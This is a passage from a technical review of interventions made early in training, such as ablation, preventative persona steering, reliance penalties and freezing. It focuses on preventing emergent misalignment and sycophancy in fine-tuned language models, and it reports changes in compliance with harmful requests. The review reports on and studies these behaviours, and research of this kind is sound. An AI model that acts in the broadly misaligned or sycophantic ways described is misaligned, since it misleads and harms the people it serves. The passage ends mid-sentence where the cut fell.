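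Later results also suggest that CAFT's effectiveness depends on which directions are ablated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT to reduce the bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. It ablated five directions taken from the average difference between fine-tuned and original activations, but substantial bias remained in every model. Ablating a poorly chosen direction can even increase misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate, but ablating one from a model with the same base that was trained on insecure code raised it significantly.

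### Is it the activations or the gradients?

CAFT changes both the forward pass and the gradient, so its success doesn't show which change matters. A reader commenting on the post by Casademunt and colleagues pointed out that zero has no special meaning along a direction in activation space. Suppose a well-behaved model usually has a value of −2 along a misalignment direction and a misaligned one has +2. Setting the value to 0 would then move the well-behaved model halfway towards misalignment, so ablation would partly steer it towards the trait.

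Casademunt and colleagues responded by splitting CAFT into two versions. One removed the direction from the activations but let the gradient pass as though nothing had been removed. The other removed the direction only from the gradient. They also replaced the ablation with a constant shift, based on the average activation along the ablated directions in the training data.

| Version | In one model | In the other model |
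|---|---|---|
| Activations only | Slightly worse than full CAFT | No reduction in misalignment |
| Gradient only | Did not work | Most of the full effect |
| Constant shift that worked | The same way as the ablation moves the activations | The opposite way |

The shifts had to be three to five times the average to come close to the full effect. In one model, ablation seems to have worked by supplying the trait, as the reader suspected. In the other, ablation apparently pushed away from the trait, and the effect came from blocking the gradient. Casademunt and colleagues were not certain why the models differed. They suggested that a model with a blocked gradient can still learn to read more strongly from the direction in later layers, or find another misaligned direction, and that one of their models may have had no easy alternative.

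Anyone ablating a direction early in fine-tuning should first record the activations' values along it, and should run both partial versions of the ablation. Setting the value to its average instead of zero avoids most of the accidental steering.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description. Ablating the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while ablating the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Ablating the chosen directions only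 after training, while the model generated its answers, was much less effective, removing 36% of the misalignment.

This result has two weaknesses. The random control removed as many directions but not necessarily as much of the activations, the same matching problem that affects sham interventions. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on (its score fell from 0.902 to zero), whereas CAFT's models kept the narrow skill. That score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so we can't tell from it whether the ablation blocked the narrow task separately or just made all the answers look better.

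Nadaf also removed the directions from the weight gradient, so that the matrices writing to the activations could not update along them. This had no effect on misalignment, which appeared in 26.6% of answers with the change and 26.7% without it. One possible reason is that existing weights can still write more along a direction when their inputs change. But Nadaf's two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not a clean comparison. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also edits weight gradients, but to try to stop a model from learning a misleading link while leaving the concept itself available.

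### Preventative steering

Preventative steering came out of research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination. To find one, researchers average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the trait, and remove it once training ends.

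A model with one adjustable number shows why it can work. Let the training data call for a trait of strength 1, let $b$ be the amount that the weights supply, and let $\epsilon$ be the amount that the steering vector supplies. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + \epsilon - 1)^2$$

and training ends at $b = 1 - \epsilon$. Once the vector is gone, $b$ is all that remains of the trait.

| Steering strength $\epsilon$ | Trait left in the weights |
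|---|---|
| −1 (away from the trait) | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |

At a strength of 1, the vector already accounts for the trait in the data, so a model that starts at $b = 0$ gets no gradient to learn it. Above 1, training pushes the weights against the trait to compensate. Below zero, training with the vector makes the trait stronger than ordinary training would. But if training continues on the same data without the vector, $b$ returns to 1 in every row, so in this model preventative steering has no lasting effect as long as the data rewards the trait.

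In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and scored the resulting model for "evil" from 0 to 100. It scored 91.7 after ordinary training, 33.3 with steering at strength 2, and 2.8 with steering at strength 9. A random vector as long as the one used at strength 2 left 98% of the trait, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

They also took a model that had already learned the trait and kept training it on the same malicious data. Steering lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with ordinary training, as the simple model predicts for a strength above 1.

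The gradient changed in the expected way as well. Before training, it pushed the activations towards the "evil" direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0122. Adding the vector reversed this to −0.0214. As Grant and colleagues raised the steering strength from zero, the loss on the malicious data first fell, reached its minimum at 0.75 and then rose. The gradient along the direction changed sign at about the same point. This follows from the chain rule, since moving every activation along $v$ changes the loss by

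$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t g_t^\top v$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$. When the sum is zero, the vector supplies about as much of the trait as the data calls for.

The reversal is only part of the explanation. In a separate test without steering, Grant and colleagues edited the gradient for one pass through the data. Forcing its "evil" component to push against the trait lowered the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait gave a score of 97.7 even on ordinary data, but this kind of edit also badly damaged the model's coherence. Deleting the component left the score almost unchanged at 89.6, so blocking the gradient along one direction did not prevent learning here, although it had in one of the CAFT models. Deleting it during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which weakened the protection but did not end it.

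In some settings, steering had little effect. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient already pushed against the hallucination direction before steering, so the vector had no push toward hallucination to reverse. Checking the gradient first takes little compute and would have revealed the problem in Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen2.5-7B, where the gradient shifted strongly and the protection was still weak.

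The vector changed the gradient most at the start of training. While the vector was present, its cosine similarity with the gradient shrank in magnitude from −0.0226 to −0.0040 by the end. The effect on behaviour also appeared early. This makes steering a natural candidate for a short early intervention, but Grant and colleagues kept the vector on for all three passes through the data, so they did not test one.

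The simple model also gives a reason not to steer away from an unwanted trait during training. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which such steering raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single seed for each condition.

### What else preventative steering changes

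A vector chosen for one trait can affect other things the model is learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious training answers in capital letters to test whether steering would block a harmless habit along with the harmful one. Steering at strength 2 reduced the share of the model's output in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering protected better against the harmful habit but suppressed the capitals further.

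Preventative steering can also reduce how well a model learns new facts. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on them rose from 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Preventative steering strong enough to keep hallucination at its original level reduced the accuracy to 79%. Subtracting the vector after training instead reduced it to 37%.

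Chen and Arditi also steered models during training on correct medical answers, which don't teach any of the traits. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, so the vector altered the model even though there was no increase in these traits to prevent. Likewise, in the simple model, a vector of strength 1 pushes $b$ to −1 if the data teaches no extra trait.

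Neither MMLU nor the trait score would detect a change in how a model handles dangerous requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested three models for such a change. They steered the models with a hallucination or sycophancy vector at strengths from 0 to 3 during training on data that teaches the trait, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

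| Model | Compliance, hallucination vector | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Compliance, sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector therefore changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the change in refusals.

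In these cases the side effect mostly made the models safer, but part of the improvement may have come from undoing damage done by the training data. With no steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the sycophancy data, which suggests that the hallucination data had weakened refusals. The results also varied by safety test. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, but its unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

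Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and reported no confidence intervals. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are probably too large to be due to chance, but Llama's rise of 3.7 points with the sycophancy vector could easily be noise, because safety scores can vary a lot with the seed.

### Penalising reliance on a concept

A penalty on reliance leaves the concept in the activations and discourages the model from using it. Fel and colleagues add a term to the ordinary loss:

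$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left((\nabla s^\top v)(h^\top v)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the output of interest and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to direction $v$, and the second measures how much of $v$ is present. Their product estimates how much the concept contributes to the output.

The researchers tested this on sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. They asked it multiple-choice questions, challenged its answers, and counted how often it gave in. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model give in more often. The preferred answers in the DPO data came mostly from a large Qwen model, and the rejected ones from a much smaller and less sycophantic Qwen model. Yet an AI judge marked fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred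 ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs made only a small difference. The model seems to have learned to be more sycophantic from the overall contrast between the two Qwen models' answers.

For the penalty, $s$ was the margin by which the model favoured the preferred answer, and $v$ was the difference in average activations between giving in and standing firm. With the penalty, training on the unchanged data kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level, and the model still gained the usual benchmark performance. Preventative steering with the same direction also did fairly well. Filtering the data, changing the reward and prompting for sycophancy during training did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy but also reduced learning. The penalty also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

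To locate the change, Fel and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the ordinary DPO model, after training, with the same blocks from the trained penalised model. The penalty acted on the activations after block 17 of 32. Single blocks from before that point transferred at most 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, and blocks from after it transferred none. Five consecutive blocks ending at or just past the penalised layer transferred up to 76%. Average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary model's.

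The transplant shows unusually directly that a difference in training is stored in a particular part of a model. Those five blocks were enough to carry most of the change, and they were also where the two models' weights differed most. This suggests that the penalty mainly changed what the earlier layers pass on, rather than how later layers use it. A transplant in the other direction would show whether the blocks are also necessary. The penalty stayed on throughout DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether further training without it would reverse the change.

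The model retained the concept of sycophancy, and a newly trained linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. The original sycophancy direction became a slightly worse detector, with its score falling from 0.981 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect.

The same penalty had a different effect in an image model. Fel and colleagues trained the model to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, and reliance penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. Penalising sensitivity alone left the background easy to detect. When the penalty applied to the product of both factors, the model stopped encoding the background at the penalised layer, because shrinking $h^\top v$ also reduces the penalty. Blocking the gradient through that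 factor prevents this. The choice of penalty therefore determines whether the intervention changes the representation or mainly how the model uses it.

A fixed direction can also become outdated during training. In the bird experiment, the model moved the background information to a new direction, much as a network rebuilds an ablated feature. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps kept it current. The method of finding the direction also mattered, because a direction that detects a concept well is not always the best one to change. With the image encoder frozen, the difference between average activations gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with about 80% for a trained probe's direction.

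*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a related penalty against emergent misalignment, applied when chosen internal features move in the directions linked to misalignment. Penalising 42 features cut misalignment by 95% and improved performance on the narrow task. Restricting only the features that rise during misalignment, or only those that fall, worked less well.

### Clamping one part while the rest learns

Clamping can reveal how one component's development depends on another's. The two-weight network shows the idea. If both weights start small and equal, their product $p$ follows

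$$\dot{p} = 2p(4 - p)$$

When both weights train together, $w_1$ barely moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off. This happens because each weight's growth depends on the size of the other. If we clamp $w_2$ at its final value of 2, $w_1$ follows $\dot{w}_1 = -4(w_1 - 2)$ and approaches 2 without the initial delay.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) applied this to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. They trained small two-layer transformers from scratch. Each input showed two images with random labels and then repeated one image, and the model had to give that image's label. The loss stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

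To find the cause of a sudden drop in loss during training, researchers fixed some of the activations at the values that a perfect circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn. With a perfect first layer, the drop came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching step, so that the network had to learn only copying, the loss declined smoothly. They concluded that three parts of the circuit had to develop together: passing information about the previous token forward, matching and copying. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of image, and copying took longer when there were more labels.

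To see how copying develops when matching already works, Singh and colleagues had to clamp the matching step during training. Relying on saved checkpoints from an ordinary run would have been misleading. When they supplied a perfect matching step to each checkpoint, the loss still dropped suddenly, because copying had developed in a network where matching was also incomplete.

In one experiment, networks trained with seven of the eight second-layer heads switched off throughout still learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head remained, but they took longer. A component can therefore speed up learning without being necessary for the final result, so an early comparison between runs may show a large effect that later disappears.

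Freezing trained weights was a less reliable test than clamping activations. Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer at the finished weights of another network and trained only the second. The second layer learned much faster when the first came from a network with the same starting seed. All the donor networks had solved the task, but they stored information along different directions, so the second layer had to learn which directions to read. Clamping the activations to values defined by the task avoids this problem, but it requires knowing the correct activations, and experimenters rarely know them for a large language model.

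## Applying an early intervention and then releasing it

In a smaller group of experiments, researchers stopped the intervention partway through training and then continued training as usual. Some early changes did permanent damage, some gave a benefit that further training erased, and one had no lasting effect on behaviour once removed.

### Critical learning periods

In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input does permanent harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether artificial networks also have one. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, but for the first $t_0$ epochs they shrank every photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again to remove fine detail. They then trained on sharp images for another 160 epochs, so every network saw as many sharp images as the control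 did, however long the blur had lasted.

Networks recovered if the images were blurred only briefly. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy fell sharply, and the error rate could reach three times the control's. Achille and colleagues also tested the timing of the blur separately from its length by fixing the length at 40 epochs and varying the starting point. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when accuracy normally rises fastest. Once accuracy had levelled off, 40 epochs of blur did little or no harm.

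The learning rate might have caused some of this. It fell by 3% per epoch, so a network whose blur ended at epoch 60 began learning from sharp images at 16% of the initial rate. But the critical period also appeared with the Adam optimiser and at a constant learning rate, where it lasted longer. It was sharper without weight decay, and the damage was worse in deeper networks.

The kind of disturbance also mattered. Networks that began training on upside-down images or shuffled labels soon caught up with the control. Networks that began with pure noise instead of images suffered, but less than those that began with blurred images. Noise contains no information about the photographs, so the loss of useful training time can't explain why blur was worse. Achille and colleagues think the blurred images taught the network that fine structure doesn't exist, while the noise taught it nothing about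 photographs. The comparison suggests that what a network learns during an intervention can harm it more than the useful training it misses.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to fine-tuning, because these networks started from random weights and blur changes the data rather than a component of the network. Kleinman and colleagues' experiment with a blocked pathway is closer to an internal intervention, but its networks also started from random weights.

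### Disagreement over where the period lies

Measuring sensitivity directly takes a complete training run for every starting point, so researchers have looked for a signal that they could read from a single run. Achille and colleagues used the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\right]$$

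Here $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ for image $x$. In ordinary training, the trace rose steeply and then fell, even though accuracy was still rising slowly. Its curve closely matched the curve of sensitivity to blur.

The same measure showed which layers the blur had damaged. A network that saw only sharp images relied mostly on its middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, a network relied on its top layers instead, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images became sharp. When the blur was removed earlier, the network partly shifted back to its middle layers.

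Achille and colleagues suggest that a network passes through a region of high curvature while it learns its features, then enters a flat region and gets stuck there. They doubt that the blur pushes the network into a separate bad basin, because the network would then either escape completely or fail completely. The damage they measured instead grew smoothly with how long the blur lasted.

In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work showed that critical periods exist but did not identify the epoch at which one ends. They define the end as the point after which computationally intensive training measures, such as adding altered copies of the images, bring little further benefit. To find it, they track the cosine distance between the current weights and the initial ones. They scale both the distance and the number of epochs by their maximum values,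 fit a straight line over five epochs at a time, and treat the period as over when the line's slope reaches 45 degrees. Dropping the extra copies, or some of the data, from that point on cut training time by up to 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

The two groups are partly measuring different things. A network can stop benefiting from extra data before or after it becomes immune to bad data. The 45-degree rule also depends on the planned length of the run. If the weights have almost stopped turning by the end, doubling the number of epochs makes the scaled curve steeper at any given epoch, so the slope reaches 45 degrees later even though the early training was identical. Fukase and colleagues chose the angle from initial experiments on networks with random starting weights, so anyone using it for fine-tuning would have to recalibrate it.

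### Training the head first

Head-first training is a well-known example of freezing layers at the start of fine-tuning. The developer first trains only the new output layer, called the head, which starts with random weights. Once the head fits the data reasonably well, the developer unfreezes the other layers.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on ten image datasets. They tested each model on images like those it had trained on (in distribution) and on images of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs (out of distribution). The averages were as follows:

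| Method | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything from the start | 85% | 59% |
| Train only the head | 83% | 66% |
| Train the head, then everything | About 86% | About 69% |

The last method ends with the same kind of training as the first, in which every layer can change, but its models were about 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar images. The early freeze therefore still had an effect after it was lifted.

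A model with two inputs shows the cause. Its output is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are pretrained features. The correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has already found good features, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new head starts at zero. In every training example $x_2$ is zero, so $b_2$ never receives a gradient. If all the weights train together, $v$ and $b_1$ both grow until $vb_1 = 2$, while $b_2$ stays at 1. As in the earlier example with a frozen weight, gradient flow keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, which gives the exact end points.

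| Treatment | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Features frozen until $v = 1$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Features frozen until the head fits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with the longest freeze gives the right answer, 2, for the unfamiliar input (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues call the uneven change in the features "distortion" and proved that it raises out-of-distribution error in a larger class of two-layer linear networks. In their real networks, head-first training changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early didn't help, because it never matched the out-of-distribution accuracy of training only the head at any point in the run.

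Ordinary fine-tuning, however, did better out of distribution than training the head alone when the pretrained features were poorer or the new images were very similar to the old ones. Kumar and colleagues' explanation also depends on the head starting untrained. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model usually keeps its existing output layer, so there is no random head to distort the features, and an early freeze may prevent much less distortion.

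The effect probably lasts because little is left to learn by the time of release. A well-trained head makes only small errors, which produce small gradients, so the features hardly change. If later training included data that the frozen features handled badly, more of the effect might disappear.

### Releasing the layers one block at a time

Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a more gradual version. They first trained only the top block of layers, then released the next block down after every $k$ steps. They varied $k$ from a single step to the value that divided the whole run equally among the blocks.

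One of their experiments is among the few that release an early freeze while fine-tuning a language model. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on English data and tested it in other languages. They used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, so the freeze applied to those matrices. Releasing blocks at around 1,000 and 1,600 steps gave some of the largest gains over standard training, about 2.3 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 1.7 points on answering questions. Releasing them much later gave poor results in both English and the other languages.

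A pretrained image model gained up to 2.7 points on one collection of unfamiliar images and 4.3 on another. Networks trained from scratch also improved on distorted images, by up to 31 points on handwritten digits but 2 to 3 on photographs. Liu and Gurevych suspect that Kumar and colleagues' mechanism operates in the pretrained models. It can't explain the gains in networks trained from scratch, because they have no pretrained features to protect.

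The size of these gains is less certain than their existence. Each figure is the best result from many release times, with each result averaged over only four runs (six for the digits). Picking the highest of many noisy results exaggerates the gain. The poor results from late release are also hard to interpret, because the total length of training was fixed and a block released later had less time to train. The experiment varied how long the freeze lasted but didn't compare freezes of equal length at the beginning and middle of the run, so it can't show that the early steps are especially important.

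### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed something much more specific while pretraining BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Partway through pretraining, some attention heads suddenly specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The loss drops steeply at the same time, and shortly afterwards the model starts to do well on BLiMP, a test of distinguishing grammatical sentences from almost identical ungrammatical ones.

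To control these heads, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on the hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i, j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention between grammatically related words, and setting $\lambda$ to zero releases the intervention.

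Keeping the penalty on throughout training made the model worse at both grammar and filling in words. Ending it after 3,000 steps made the model slightly better than the control at first. The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on them before testing it.

| Penalty | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
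|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| First 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

At 100,000 steps, the only significant advantage of the brief penalty was a loss lower by 0.02, and by 300,000 steps that advantage had gone. The 0.02 may be a slight overestimate, because Chen and colleagues chose the 3,000-step penalty because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. The intervention was also weaker than its length suggests. The learning rate rose over the first 10,000 steps, and if it rose linearly, the 3,000 penalised steps were equivalent to about 450 steps at the full rate.

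The timing of the release had a large effect. Under the penalty, BERT began to lower its loss in another way at around step 6,000, apparently by relying on words further away in the text. Releasing the penalty during this change produced the worst models on every measure. Releasing it later did less damage to overall quality, but the grammatical heads no longer formed in their usual burst. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the models 50,000 steps after each release, so unequal recovery time doesn't explain it.

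An undisturbed training run may be a poor guide to sensitive periods, and so to when an intervention should end, because the intervention can change when the model learns. In ordinary BERT, an approximation of Fisher information rose sharply while the grammatical heads were forming, well after step 10,000. But the worst time to release the penalty was around step 6,000, when the *penalised* model was changing quickly.

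The control and the briefly penalised model still differed after their quality scores matched. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible words at the end, and found a larger difference than the average between two ordinary models with different seeds. The CKA similarity of their representations, however, had returned towards the average for two ordinary models. The brief penalty may therefore have had a lasting effect on the model's predictions without making them better or worse. The evidence for this is weak, because three seeds give only three pairs of ordinary models from which to estimate the noise floor.

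### Lifting the constraint on narrow misalignment

The clearest case of an effect that did not last after the intervention was released comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

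They then tried to make a model that was bad only at medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. To bring general misalignment down to zero they had to dilute the bad examples so heavily that the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either. What did work was a penalty on changing the model's answers outside medicine:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}$$

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities on non-medical text have moved from those of the original chat model. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

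Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model became generally misaligned, whether they trained a single steering vector or LoRA matrices. In the steering-vector case, they saw the vector turn back towards the general solution.

Their other measurements explain why the model returned to the general solution. That solution had a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow one, with smaller changes to the weights. It was also more robust when they added noise to the trained weights. Once the penalty was removed, the gradient led away from the narrow solution. Starting there could not keep the model in place, because no barrier or flat region separated it from a better fit.

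In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested a possible reason why a generally misaligned model predicts bad medical answers better than a narrow one. The narrow model may have to identify a question as medical before giving bad advice, and uncertainty about this would raise its loss. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the next word of a bad answer a probability of 0.9. A narrow model that assigns only a 95% probability to the question being medical would give that word about 0.86, which raises the loss on it from 0.11 to 0.16. The researcher hadn't yet tested this explanation.

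Soligo and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding the penalty to a model that was already generally misaligned, and the model eventually learned the narrow solution. In both directions, the current loss determined the broad behaviour, regardless of the starting point. Path dependence was therefore low, at least for this behaviour, though the models may still have kept smaller traces of their history in their weights or activations.

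Kumar and colleagues' freeze differs from this penalty in what later training rewards. After head-first training, the model already fits its data, so later steps put little pressure on it to undo the effect of the freeze. After the penalty on the narrow model is removed, every batch of medical advice pushes the model to change. Before running an early intervention, an experimenter can ask whether the training data will still favour the behaviour it blocked. If so, the behaviour will probably return.

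### Choosing the window

Intervening as early as possible is a poor rule. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested when to intervene to change how a transformer with 3 million parameters formed induction heads. In each 15,000-step training run, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict by copying, but only during one 500-step window. They tried five different windows, using the same starting weights and data order each time.

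| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Formed at about step 7,000 |
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed, or failed to form stably |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Formed much as in the control, but stayed strong for longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

So the same push hindered learning at one time and helped it at another. Lee and colleagues could predict from the control run which would happen. They estimated how closely the losses on different induction tokens moved together when the model's weights varied slightly. The push helped once these losses had begun to move together increasingly closely, which suggests that the model was then learning a single skill that applied to all of those tokens.

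This design compares equal interventions at different times, which most of the other experiments don't do. However, it has only one run per window, and it reweights the data during pretraining rather than changing a component during fine-tuning. Intervening in the later windows also mainly changed when the heads formed. The control formed them too, so a comparison made only at the end of training might have shown little difference.

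The useful time to intervene against emergent misalignment may come after the model has learned most of its fine-tuning task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested checkpoints along the way. Seven combinations of model and seed became broadly misaligned. For each, they identified the last checkpoint at which the model was not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the model had made, on average, 93% of its progress on writing insecure code.

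That average covers a wide range. The share of the task already learned ranged from 75% to 100%, and the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of a 40-step run. In Qwen3-235B, changing only the seed moved that checkpoint from step 24 to step 12, so a window chosen from one run could easily miss the right moment in the next.

The result also comes from observing ordinary training, without an early intervention that was later released. It suggests when a developer might safely stop training, but not when they could release an intervention. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment became detectable only after step 8, so an intervention that ended at that step would end before the behaviour it was meant to prevent appeared. It could still work if the internal change starts before the behaviour does.

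There is some evidence that this can happen. With a weaker KL penalty, some of Soligo and colleagues' models gave no misaligned answers at first, but began to do so when the trained weights were scaled up. The models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. A checkpoint that passes a behavioural test may likewise already contain the start of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein's criterion makes this more likely, because a real difference can be too small to reach statistical significance.

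*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives another reason for caution. In its tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one type of data, none combined better broad alignment with an equal or lower training loss. This doesn't directly contradict the 93% figure, since a model can write insecure code almost as well as its final version while its loss is still higher. But it does suggest that, in some settings, avoiding misalignment requires a worse fit to the training data, and that adjusting the schedule won't remove this trade-off.

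In *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Kannan (2024) looked for a sensitive window within fine-tuning. Kannan trained two sizes of GPT-2 on trivia questions for 12,000 iterations. At nine evenly spaced points, Kannan took a new steering vector for honesty from the model and added it to the last layer's activations when computing part of the loss. Scores in both models peaked with steering at iterations 3,600 and 9,600. The smaller model's peak scores were 0.47 and 0.58, compared with 0.20 without steering.

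These peaks are weak evidence of a critical period. Each evaluation used 100 questions and gave full marks for any answer that admitted ignorance, so a model could raise its score by declining to answer more often. In the smaller model, after correction for multiple comparisons, the two peaks differed significantly only from the interventions at iterations 4,800 and 7,200. The steering vector also differed between intervention points, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of the vector. Kannan also didn't follow the models through a fixed amount of ordinary training after the steering ended.

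### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to make an early internal change while fine-tuning a language model, release it, and compare the later effects with those of both a sham change and an equal change made later. Liu and Gurevych's experiment with XLM-RoBERTa comes closest, because it releases the frozen blocks and then continues with ordinary training. It would still need one run that freezes an equally large but randomly chosen set of blocks, and another that freezes the original blocks for the same number of steps in the middle of training. Every run would also need the same amount of training after the release.

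Preventative steering would be another good candidate. A researcher could apply it for the first tenth of fine-tuning and compare that run with two others, one with a random vector of equal length in its place and one with the same trait vector applied later. The training examples should be neutral once the steering stops, because further training on data that induces the trait would probably bring it back in every run and hide any effect of the timing.

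## Testing whether the mark survives further training

To find out whether an early change left a lasting mark, an experimenter puts the altered model and its matched control through the same later training and then compares their behaviour and internals again. Let $m$ be any score, such as accuracy or answer length, and write $m'_k$ and $m_k$ for the scores of the altered model and the control after $k$ steps of later training. The share of the original effect that remains is

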